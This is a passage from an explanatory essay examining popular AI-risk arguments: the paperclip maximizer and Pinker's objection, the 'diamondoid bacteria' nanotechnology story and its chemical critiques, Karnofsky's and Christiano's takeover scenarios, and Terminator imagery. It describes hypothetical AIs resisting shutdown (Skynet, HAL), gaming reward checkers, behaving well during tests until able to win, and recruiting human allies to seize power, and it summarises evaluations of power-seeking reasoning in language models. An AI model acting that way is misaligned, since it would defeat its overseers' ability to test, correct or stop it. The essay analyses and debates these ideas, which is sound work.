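The first two premises seem right. The third is the weak one, and Pinker doesn't argue for it separately. Understanding a wish is different from being moved by it. A good con man succeeds because he understands precisely what his victim wants. Pinker makes much the same distinction a little earlier in the book, where he argues that being intelligent is different from wanting something, so an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anybody. By the same reasoning, it's hard to see why intelligence should make a machine want to please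 people.

An early form of the objection appeared within a year of Bostrom's paper. On SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, Keith Henson suggested that if a paperclip maker started to think about what paperclips are for, it might switch to plastic ones, then to report covers, and finally to magnetic storage, which removes the need to hold papers together. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson's machine has the goal of helping people organise documents, whereas a machine whose only goal is paperclips could have complete knowledge of offices and no reason to act on it.

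Yudkowsky gave Harris a longer version of the reply, in which a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become extremely good at making paperclips. They would still grow food and do scientific research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips, and they would defend themselves against anyone who threatened production. Nobody would call this civilisation stupid. Yudkowsky claimed that a machine could be just as effective if it wanted paperclips for their own sake. He said it could understand goodness completely and still keep making paperclips.

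The reply shows that a clever paperclip maximizer is possible, but not that anybody is likely to build one. Pinker also doubts that people clever enough to design such a powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Yudkowsky agrees that the factory version depends on somebody being that foolish, but in his own version the engineers can't tell what goal their training has produced. Testing would help them if the AI behaved the same way during the tests as it would afterwards. But an AI that understood people well enough to satisfy Pinker's second premise might also understand that it was being tested.

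Premise 3 would be true of an AI whose goal was to do what people meant. Bostrom suggested something close to this in the paper that introduced the paperclips, writing that we could reduce the danger from careless wording by asking a superintelligence to work out "the real intention of our request". The objection therefore works against scenarios in which an AI has the goal of carrying out people's wishes but misreads them. If the AI has a different goal, the objection fails, and the question is again whether its makers can give it the goal they intend.

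### Chiang's reading

In a BuzzFeed article, *The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that a superintelligence like the paperclip maximizer, which pursues one goal at any cost, looks a lot like a modern company pursuing profit. Technology billionaires such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk expect an AI to stop at nothing because that is their own attitude, he wrote, and they had unintentionally created "a devil in their own image".

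Scott Alexander replied in 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted that superintelligent AIs would resemble companies, and he thought this was because both would be optimisers, as is evolution, which favours whatever reproduces best. But he rejected the step from "this AI resembles capitalism" to "this AI is nothing to worry about". A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible.

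Alexander also pointed out that the idea came from Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, rather than from Silicon Valley. The billionaires took it up later, so a diagnosis of their motives doesn't apply to the people who thought of it. And even if a billionaire had thought of it, his reasons for believing it wouldn't make it false.

The first commenter under the post complained that Alexander hadn't answered Chiang on the substance. That is partly fair, since Alexander gives little reason to believe that a superintelligence would behave like the one in the story. Chiang's suspicion has some merit, because businesspeople who find it obvious that any intelligent agent would grab everything it could may be generalising from their own habits. Whether they are right depends on arguments about instrumental convergence like Gallow's and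 Tarsney's, which neither Chiang nor Alexander discusses.

Chiang's comparison helps to answer Pinker, though Chiang didn't intend it to. Alexander says that Facebook in a sense "knows" that people value meaningful offline relationships, because it consists of human beings who know this. The company has no incentive to act on the knowledge. A real organisation can therefore have all the understanding Pinker asks for and still pursue something else. The comparison gives much less support to the story's later steps. Employees can refuse an order or resign, and governments can fine a company or break it up, but the machine in the story has no staff and has already defeated everyone who might stop it.

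### Language models

When Pinker wrote *Enlightenment Now*, no AI could reliably work out what people meant. Chatbots now do this routinely, often from poorly worded requests, and when Thorstad asked GPT-4o to give everybody tumours for the sake of cancer research, it refused. The popular version is therefore much less convincing as a story about a careless order. A current language model running a paperclip factory would make plenty of mistakes, but it's hard to believe it would think the owner wanted the Earth dismantled.

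Outer misalignment is still a problem because engineers shape a model's goals with rewards as well as instructions, and the program that assigns the rewards may have no understanding of the task. When a model learns to solve mathematical problems, for example, a simple checker may only compare its final answer with the correct one. If the model finds a way to satisfy the checker without doing what the engineers wanted, the reward will reinforce that behavior, as happened with the upended Lego brick. The popular version is therefore still fairly accurate about how rewards can go wrong, although it is out of date about how models handle requests.

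An AI's understanding alone does not rebut the version Yudkowsky says he intended, because he never supposed that his AI was confused. But language models do weaken that version in two other ways.

The goals of AI systems are unlikely to be "randomly rolled". A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards it for anything, so its goals will probably be related to human ones. Harris mentioned that the physicist David Deutsch expects AIs to be like our descendants, with values that grow out of ours, and this sounds more plausible now than it did in 2018. The documented cases of inner misalignment also seem less extreme than Yudkowsky's. The system that collected keys and ignored the chests had the wrong goal, but one closely connected with its training.

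Language models also may not hold on to a goal as firmly as the machine in the story does. Bostrom compares a superintelligence that protects its goal to a true friend, who doesn't want to become someone who would hurt you. But he limits this argument to a system with "a definite, declarative goal-structure" and one clear top goal, and he recommends building it that way. He admits that humans are not like this. Language models aren't obviously like this either, since their makers never wrote a top goal into them. Yudkowsky told Harris that human values can change as people become smarter, but that a paperclip maximizer's would not. Nobody yet knows whether a much more capable language model would be more like a human or a paperclip maximizer in this respect.

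Molecular squiggles have therefore become a poor picture of how inner misalignment would probably look. An AI is more likely to end up with goals that are recognisably human but wrong in some important respect. This is closer to the subtler failure in Bostrom's paper, a world that looks good but lacks something essential. Such goals could still be dangerous, and they would be harder to notice.

Researchers have begun to test whether language models seek resources and avoid being switched off, as the AI in the story does. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) presents a test called InstrumentalEval, whose 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people.

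Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave all 76 tasks to one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points during the later part of its training. The model was trained first to imitate good examples, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally to solve problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, with a reward whenever an automatic checker approved the result. At each point, GPT-4o classified the answers by whether they contained the kind of reasoning the test measures.

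| Point in training | Answers with such reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16% to 36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28% to 49% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 46.1% | 34% to 58% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 22.4% | 13% to 32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5% to 20% |

The rate of power-seeking reasoning rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting level. It should have kept rising if rewarding a model for success steadily made it more inclined to seek power. Between imitation and the end of training, the model stopped showing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started showing it on 3. Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the pattern came from the wording of the tasks, 41 of which use openly harmful language, but wording explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. In a larger model from the same family, the rate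 fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between imitation and the end of training, though they call that result preliminary.

The fall is more trustworthy than the rise. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but on only 55% at step 200, where the rate was highest. GPT-4o marked nearly half of the answers at that step as positive, and a judge choosing at random would have agreed with it about half the time. The true peak could therefore be much higher or lower than 46%.

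Even the fall is weak evidence about the paperclip maximizer. Instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will seek resources when they would help with its goal, and copying itself to another computer doesn't help a model solve an equation. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may not create the open-ended pressure towards power that broader training could. They also stress that the test measures what a model writes and can't establish what it wants. An AI that secretly wanted paperclips and recognised the test would have good reason to score low.

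## Killing everyone with nanotechnology

In the paperclip story, the machine has already beaten everyone who might stop it by the time its factories spread, but the story never explains how. The best-known answer is Yudkowsky's story of microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Unlike the paperclip story, it makes claims about chemistry and laboratory work that scientists can check, and a few have.

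### From grey goo to "diamondoid bacteria"

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way for machines to build objects by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. He also worried about machines that copied themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Robert Freitas quotes a passage in which Drexler imagines artificial plants that crowd out real ones, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

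University of Toronto Magazine describes grey goo as a "theoretical extreme" that science fiction writers seized on. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), for example, features swarms of tiny robots that infect people. By then many readers associated nanotechnology mainly with such swarms. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had sketched a worst case because he feared that people would be too charmed by the benefits to consider the risks. He hadn't expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate discussion of the subject, or scientists to deny his original ideas to distance themselves from the swarms. He wished he had picked a duller name. Bostrom's paperclip example later had a similar reception.

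Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. A stationary factory the size of a desktop printer would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. This argument is more reassuring about accidents than about a hostile AI, which would have the incentive that manufacturers lack. Drexler thought the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology.

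In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. The AI works out how proteins fold, has proteins made to its own design, and uses them as crude first tools to build better ones. He supposed that it might get from protein folding to molecular nanotechnology in about a week, which at its speed would amount to more than 19,000 years of thinking. He stressed that this was only a scenario he had thought of, and that with that much time he would probably think of a better one.

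In a version from about 2013, nobody dies. Yudkowsky wanted to show that a superintelligence wouldn't have to earn money before becoming powerful, because it could rearrange matter however it liked.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal, includes a scenario in which an AI kills everyone. The AI again orders some molecules and finds a helper who doesn't know what they are for. The result is a tiny factory that builds "diamondoid bacteria", which live on sunlight and air, spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and strike all at once. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase on Twitter in September 2021, but Drexler had already described omnivorous artificial bacteria in his 1986 book.

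### What the story has to show

*AGI Ruin* presents the story as a "lower-bound model", a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do. Its general claim is that a sufficiently capable mind with almost any way of affecting the world could gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as his example because he thinks detailed analysis has already shown that some very powerful forms of it are physically possible.

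A lower bound has to be achievable. A high jumper who claims she can clear at least two metres must be able to clear two metres, even if she might clear more. The nanotechnology story is therefore more open to technical criticism than the paperclips were. It requires that the machines be possible and that an AI be able to make them quickly, starting with the equipment people already have. Drexler's calculations are mainly about whether the machines are possible.

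Nanotechnology appears in three other places in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky treats the ability to build it as one sign that a misaligned AI is capable enough to be fatal. He argues that somebody will have to use AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example is nanomachines that destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he doesn't advocate this. He also uses nanotechnology as an example of a task that an AI couldn't learn through a million failed attempts, because each attempt would cost too much. He could replace all three examples, but a reader who thinks nanotechnology is a fantasy will find much of the list unconvincing, not just the death scene.

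### titotal's investigation

titotal, the blogger who took pieces away from Stockfish, is a computational physicist who simulates matter at very small scales. titotal (2023), in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, set out to discover what the phrase meant and how close anyone had come to building such a thing.

In chemistry, diamondoids are molecules of carbon and hydrogen whose carbon atoms form strong, rigid cages. The simplest is adamantane. Molecular nanotechnology enthusiasts use the word more loosely, for almost any very stiff and strong material, including sapphire, which contains no carbon. "Diamondoid bacteria" is not a scientific term. titotal could not find it in the scientific literature, and warned that people who looked it up would conclude that Yudkowsky was making things up.

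Scientists had, however, tried to build things out of diamondoid. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would push each atom or small group of atoms into place. From the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose leading members were Freitas and Ralph Merkle, tried to develop this for diamond. The group planned to get the basic operation working, then assemble complicated molecules, then do this on a large scale, and finally build a factory that could make another factory. It expected to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

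They never completed the first stage. One of their papers simulates a tool that deposits two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool can't grip atoms at this scale, so it has to form a chemical bond with them and break it at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away.

In the simulation, the carbon atoms readily bond to the surface, which lowers their energy by about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away without them then takes about 5 electronvolts. A machine could supply that much, but pulling the atoms back off the surface takes less, so they tend to come away with the tool. This happened in four out of five simulated attempts with a germanium tip and in every attempt with a silicon one. A later paper claimed that the germanium tip worked every time in a more advanced simulation,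 which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two tools that touched might fuse, or that one might pull hydrogen off the other and become useless.

Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced a few poor images. Diamond surfaces are hard to prepare, and a microscope tip that loses its shape on one takes a long time to repair. Without a clear image, nobody could have known whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration appears to have ended in the early 2010s without putting even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

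Other scientists have done impressive things with single atoms and molecules. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled the company's initials by sliding xenon atoms across a surface. A British team has built a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a molecule and puts it down elsewhere. Chemists have raced molecular cars at up to 300 nanometres an hour, at which crossing a finger would take about eight years. titotal considers machines made from DNA the most promising line of work. But Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with the probes that move single atoms. titotal guessed that at the current pace a nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it was possible.

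### What a superintelligence would change

Human failures are not direct evidence of what a superintelligence could do. titotal admits that this part of the case is speculative, but expects that even a very capable AI would need a lot of time. The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for anything complicated, so physicists use approximations, and someone has to test the results in a laboratory. An AI that can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute couldn't prepare that many diamond samples in the same time or make a delivery arrive sooner.

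An AI could hire people to do the experiments, but the work would go at human speed. It could instead have people build an automated laboratory, but that would probably take several years. It couldn't use nanotechnology to speed up the work, since it wouldn't have any yet. titotal also thinks people would have a good chance of noticing.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that titotal should have asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. The commenter gave this about a 50% chance, but only about 5% for a nanofactory made of diamondoid. titotal gave the diamondoid version between 0 and 10%, and was over 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible. Both called their numbers guesses, and their estimates for diamondoid were close. They disagreed about how long the research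 would take and whether a million superintelligences would work together at all, since some might betray the others to get a better deal from humans.

In another discussion, a commenter imagined ten thousand of the best scientists and engineers, with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and no useful experiments. The commenter thought they had perhaps a 40% chance of designing a working nanofactory at the first attempt. This thought experiment isolates the disagreement well, because titotal's argument depends on thought being a poor substitute for experiments. But it's hard to see what the 40% could be based on, since every real engineer has learned from designs that failed.

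### AlphaFold and protein folding

Yudkowsky gives one good example of sceptics underestimating AI. In *AGI Ruin* he recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem without computers the size of planets, and says this objection has been less common since AlphaFold 2. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, made by the London company DeepMind, predicts that shape from the chain. The usual verdict is that it mostly solved the problem, as in the title of *AI Mostly Solves Protein Folding* (2020).

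This answers the critics. They had called one step in the story practically impossible, and people then did it on ordinary computers without a superintelligence. Anyone who now calls another step practically impossible should be a bit less confident.

But AlphaFold's success addresses only that objection. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment over several decades, so it is poor evidence that an AI can do without experiments. No similar collection exists for reactions on the surface of diamond. Predicting the shape of a given protein is also different from designing proteins that assemble themselves into a working factory, and the factory would still have to make things that aren't protein. titotal asks why a wobbly biological machine would be better than a rigid, computer-controlled instrument at keeping two sticky tools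 apart.

Yudkowsky's 2006 version starts its one-week countdown when the AI becomes able to solve protein folding. People have had most of that ability since 2020 and still can't build the nanomachines. The AI in the scenario thinks a million times faster than they do, but protein folding has turned out to be one of several obstacles.

*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* makes a different objection to his reasoning. Proteins in living things fold reliably because evolution had billions of years to select the ones that do, so they don't show that folding is an easy problem. In general the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This is correct but does little to weaken the story, because a designer could stick to proteins whose folding is easy to predict.

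### "Covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky commented briefly on titotal's post, endorsing another commenter's reply and saying that he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" because it made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond atom by atom. He now tried to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria instead.

titotal thought this was worse. In a covalent bond two atoms share electrons, and it is the most common kind of bond in organic chemistry. Every bacterium alive is full of them, so the new phrase doesn't distinguish the imaginary machines from the ones in yoghurt. Strong bonds can also be a disadvantage, because a machine that assembles things has to be able to let go of them.

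In a longer comment, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent engineer could do far better than biology. The chains inside a protein are strong, but much weaker forces, which he compared to static cling, hold the folded parts together. In diamond, covalent bonds run all the way through. He argued that evolution uses the weaker design because it can only make small changes, each of which has to be useful at the time, whereas an engineer can change several things at once.

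The blogger bhauth replied point by point in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, arguing that Yudkowsky had confused the strength of bonds with the strength of objects, which depends heavily on structure and how cracks spread. Thin films of artificial diamond, for example, have less tensile strength than carbon fibre and are less reliable. Animals and plants have often evolved strength where they need it, and spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same volume.

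bhauth also rejected the suggestion that evolution had simply failed to discover diamond bones. Adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive intermediate molecules, which form only in extreme conditions and which enzymes can't stabilise. The body can make bone mineral from ions that dissolve in water and that proteins can carry. A biochemist agreed in the comments. Another reader with some knowledge of chemistry suggested ways an enzyme might manage it, and after some discussion accepted that it would be very hard.

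These objections undermine Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that biology must leave enormous room for improvement, but they don't prove that it leaves little. One commenter pointed out that engineers who control a material's structure finely enough can get close to the strength its bonds allow in theory, as evolution did with spider silk. Others asked why strength mattered so much. People already make materials far stronger than flesh, and this hasn't given anyone the power to kill everybody.

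Someone suggested that Yudkowsky could just say "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". titotal would have much preferred this, as an accurate statement of what Yudkowsky believes. A chemist would find this wording hard to refute, but it is no longer much of a lower bound, since it doesn't specify anything the AI could definitely do.

### Two arguments about what is left

Yudkowsky's defenders say that none of this matters much, because the story was only an example. Set out in steps, their argument is:

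1. An AI that wanted control would use whatever method worked, and would be better than people at finding one.
2. Nanotechnology is one method among many.
3. Evidence against one method says little about the others.
4. So the critique hardly reduces the chance of an AI takeover.

The opposing argument starts from what nanotechnology does in the story. It kills people, but it also replaces them. Chips, electricity and repairs all come from a world economy that human workers run, and an AI that killed the workers would soon break down without them. A disease might do the killing, but it can't run a power station. So the other side argues:

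1. An AI that wants to survive can't get rid of people until it has something to replace their work.
2. To build the replacement before anyone notices, it would need a technology that is fast, easy to hide and self-sufficient.
3. Nanotechnology is the main candidate, and it would probably take years of experiments that people could observe.
4. So an AI that appeared in a world like the present one probably couldn't take over suddenly and without warning.

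Both arguments could be right, because the first is about whether a takeover happens and the second is about how quickly and visibly it happens. But the first argument is weaker at step 3 than it looks. The stickiness of germanium tools only hinders building with diamond, but if titotal is right that experiments are slow, many of the alternatives would be slower too, because they also depend on new technology.

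The second argument is weakest at step 2, because an AI might not need to hide anything. Companies already want to build data centres and robots. A patient AI could cooperate while people built the workforce that would replace them, and turn on them afterwards. Its preparations would look like economic growth. The critique therefore counts strongly against a takeover in the near future by an AI with few resources, but only slightly against one that comes after people have automated most of the economy.

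That difference affects what people should do. If a single system could kill everyone within days of becoming clever enough, the only safe policy would be to prevent anyone from building it. If the system needed years and a lot of equipment, governments could watch for the preparations, and defenders could use AI systems of their own. Yudkowsky's warning that we have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" would also be less severe. There would still be a first AI able to win, but people might have seen weaker systems try and fail by then.

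### Takeover without exotic technology

Two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. But he considers the nanotechnology story very unlikely, because he thinks AI will improve gradually. Before any system can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he argues, slightly weaker ones will either kill people "in more boring ways" or transform research and development.

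Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training selects against systems that hold back. So by the time an AI could develop nanotechnology, people would already have seen other AIs do something only slightly less impressive. This argument makes the surprise in Yudkowsky's story less likely, even if the chemistry works. It doesn't rule out a coup, since people can know a system is very capable and still be wrong about its goals.

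Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, offered a more detailed alternative in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposed that a company trains an AI about as capable as a skilled human, without assuming superintelligence or any new kind of weapon. The computers used for the training would then be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies for about a year. Those copies could earn money, do research and win human allies through persuasion, bribes or threats. The allies could buy property and fill it with servers and other equipment, giving the AIs a place to operate that the authorities would struggle to identify or shut down.

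This version is easier to believe, because it replaces a leap in technology with a very large number of workers. It also gives up a good deal:

| Story | What the AI needs first | What people could notice beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "Diamondoid bacteria" | A technology that nobody has shown to work | Almost nothing |
| Christiano's coup | AI systems in charge of research, and perhaps of armed robots | Several years of increasingly capable AI |
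| Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies | Wide use of AI, and human allies | A vast new workforce, and property changing hands |

Karnofsky's AIs depend on human power stations and chip factories for much longer than Yudkowsky's. They also have to coordinate in secret while people are using them all day. titotal's doubt about whether superintelligences would cooperate applies here too, although copies of a single model might have more similar goals than separate systems would. One critic of Karnofsky's essay questioned whether companies could manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, or find uses for them outside a few industries, but still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and didn't think it depended on such large numbers.

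Yudkowsky also wanted the nanotechnology story to stop readers from picturing a war that humans could fight, and to make them consider that a much more intelligent opponent might win before humans knew it was trying. Karnofsky's story loses this point, because readers who imagine an army of human-level workers picture a war again and start to plan for it. But Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, which argues that the risk from AI deserves to be taken seriously, names the "sci-fi" elements in such scenarios as a common reason why people dismiss it.

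Recent scenarios mostly no longer have the AI kill everyone with nanotechnology. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, the AI uses biological weapons, and only after people have spent years helping it build a robot economy that can run without them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario from the same year, the AI, Sable, uses a virus. Titotal's objections apply less to these two scenarios than to *AGI Ruin*.

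Nanotechnology still comes up when people discuss how long an AI would need human help. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant rejected a possible middle position, that even a superintelligence running on very few chips would have to rely on people and their infrastructure for some time because it couldn't know things it had no way of finding out, including how to build nanotechnology. The participant rejected this even assuming that exotic nanotechnology doesn't exist. Others have argued that ordinary biotechnology, pushed much further, could do most of what Drexler wanted from his machines. If they are right, the second argument is much weaker, because cells already copy themselves and collect their own energy.

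One participant in these debates accepted that an AI might need far less experimental data than people expect. They concluded that biology laboratories may be a bad place to use advanced AI, because it could learn a lot there and might influence which experiments people run. They also suggested a worldwide warning system for the technologies that a takeover would probably require. Such a system would be useless if an AI needed only a week and one unwitting helper, as in Yudkowsky's story, but it could work if titotal is right that an AI would need years of experiments.

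## Terminator imagery

Bostrom and Yudkowsky invented their stories to explain something about AI, but James Cameron made *The Terminator* (1984) to entertain people. In the film and its sequels, the military network Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends killer robots after the survivors, sometimes through time. The link with AI risk came later, mostly from journalists and critics.

In his 2018 conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 study of British opinion by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, says British tabloids often did so even with harmless AI news. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* reported on a technology survey that also asked about driverless cars and household robots. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls a 2023 headline warning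 that evil superhuman robots would "Rise Up Like the Terminator". BBC News' *Why Terminator* (2019) criticised this habit, then asked readers whether they would have clicked on the story without its killer robot photo.

Critics of AI risk use the image too. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker describes a "Robopocalypse" commonly illustrated with stills from the films. Many people who take the risk seriously reject the comparison. Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* denies that machines will turn on us "Terminator-style", and quotes Stephen Hawking saying that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Critics who show that the films are silly are therefore often refuting a claim that the other side already rejects.

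### What the films get right and wrong

| In the films | In the takeover argument |
|---|---|
| The military puts Skynet in charge of its weapons | Unnecessary, though it would make a takeover easier |
| Human-shaped robots hunt people down | Unnecessary, because an AI could act through ordinary machines or through people |
| Skynet treats all of humanity as an enemy | Hostility is unnecessary if people are in the way of some other goal |
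| Humans fight back for years and can win | Conflicts with the premise that a capable enough AI would succeed |

The weapons are less far-fetched than they look. Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the Terminator, and cited Christiano's scenarios in support. In one of these, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean influence over people through persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources of all kinds, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario was more like *Terminator*. Matthews accepted the correction.

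The robots are more misleading. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, told BBC News that the best systems of 2019 couldn't control the body of a mouse. That is a good reason not to expect a Terminator. But in Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions of AI workers have no bodies and do their damage with money and human allies. Somebody who pictures the danger as an armed robot may feel safe for as long as real robots are clumsy.

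The war is probably the biggest difference. In an Effective Altruism Forum post defending the comparison, skluug admits that the films make it a roughly fair fight and that the machines never do anything very clever. This is probably because there would be no film if humans didn't stand a chance. skluug concludes that advocates who believe in superintelligence should call the real risk "worse than Terminator".

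### Skynet and the off switch

People usually object to the Terminator comparison because the films' machines hate humans. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that crazy science fiction had damaged work on AI risk and ridiculed the idea of robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity". Harris had similarly told Yudkowsky that nobody was really worried about machines becoming spontaneously malicious.

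skluug points out that Skynet doesn't hate anybody. In the first film a character explains that it came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. The second film has more detail. The military removes human decisions from strategic defence, Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. skluug describes this as instrumental convergence, because Skynet attacks people who could stop it.

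This is a good reading of the film, and it refutes the claim that the films are only about malice. But instrumental convergence is a claim about the means to a goal, so the AI needs to have one. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which skluug also mentions, it does. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it thinks this would put the mission at risk. The account of Skynet in the second film doesn't mention a goal. Viewers could infer one from the fact that a defence network can't defend anything while it is off, but they could just as easily conclude that Skynet became self-aware and was afraid to die.

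Skynet would have had the same reason to resist its operators if it had never become self-aware but was still planning how to defend the country. If it had become self-aware but wanted nothing, it would have had no reason to resist. Its self-awareness, the film's turning point, is therefore irrelevant to the argument, and a viewer who takes that turning point seriously may wait for signs of consciousness when they should be asking what a system is trying to do.

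The film is also too reassuring about warning signs. Skynet attacks only after its operators notice that something is wrong and try to shut it down. Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi would behave well until it expected to win, so its operators would have no such warning.

skluug dismisses the time travel quickly. People who ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator* aren't asking whether a cyborg will come from the future to kill somebody's mother. They want to know whether machines might exterminate humanity, and skluug thinks the honest answer is yes, they might. An advocate who denies the resemblance and then describes an AI that wipes everyone out will confuse the audience or look evasive. skluug suspects that advocates deny it mainly because they don't want to sound crazy.

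The researchers who spoke to BBC News in 2019 had a different complaint. Bengio said the films didn't fit "the current understanding of how AI systems are built". He thought superintelligence was very far off and perhaps impossible. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook's AI laboratory said machines with general intelligence were an unrealistic prospect because progress still came from training systems in very specific skills. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, preferred to call much of the field "computers and statistics".

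skluug's defence doesn't answer them. It is about what would motivate a powerful AI, and they doubted that anyone would build one in the foreseeable future. On that question skluug offers only the premise that we may eventually create AI more powerful than ourselves. Grefenstette's reason has aged badly, however, because a single language model can now write software, translate and discuss medicine. Bengio's doubt about fundamental obstacles is harder to test.

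The researchers the BBC quoted also worried that killer robots would distract people from harm that AI was already doing. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, said AI was helping to destroy democracies and corrupt economies. The BBC also mentioned China's use of face recognition against Uighurs. Both concerns are legitimate, but they are about what the public should pay attention to first, and someone could accept every example and still think an AI takeover was possible.

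skluug also hopes that the films could be useful. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects from space hitting the Earth, coincided with political support for asteroid defence. But those films came out after astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter, and Ord himself was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. Viewers of *The Terminator* had no real event of that kind to compare it with.

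Perhaps the best policy is to acknowledge the resemblance where it exists. If someone asks whether AI risk is like *Terminator*, one could answer that an AI might well resist its operators for the same reason Skynet does, but wouldn't need robots, hatred or a nuclear war.

### Why would a machine want to dominate?

A more serious objection is that machines would have no wish for power in the first place. It appears in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which Yann LeCun (2019), then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

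1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals have an instinct to survive, and some have a drive to dominate, because natural selection favoured these traits.
3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no such instincts and will pursue whatever goals we give them.
4. A system without those instincts has no reason to take over.
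5. So an accidental AI takeover is very unlikely.

LeCun and Zador support this with examples from zoology. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are clever too, and mostly live alone. LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

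Their account of intelligence is almost the same as Bostrom's, and he would agree that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it. The elephant example is therefore good evidence for a point most of their opponents already accept. The disputed claim is that only an instinct could give a machine a reason to seek power.

When LeCun shared the article online, a commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would reduce its earnings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point mathematically. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* collects the long argument that followed. The Next Web (2019) reported on the argument that October.

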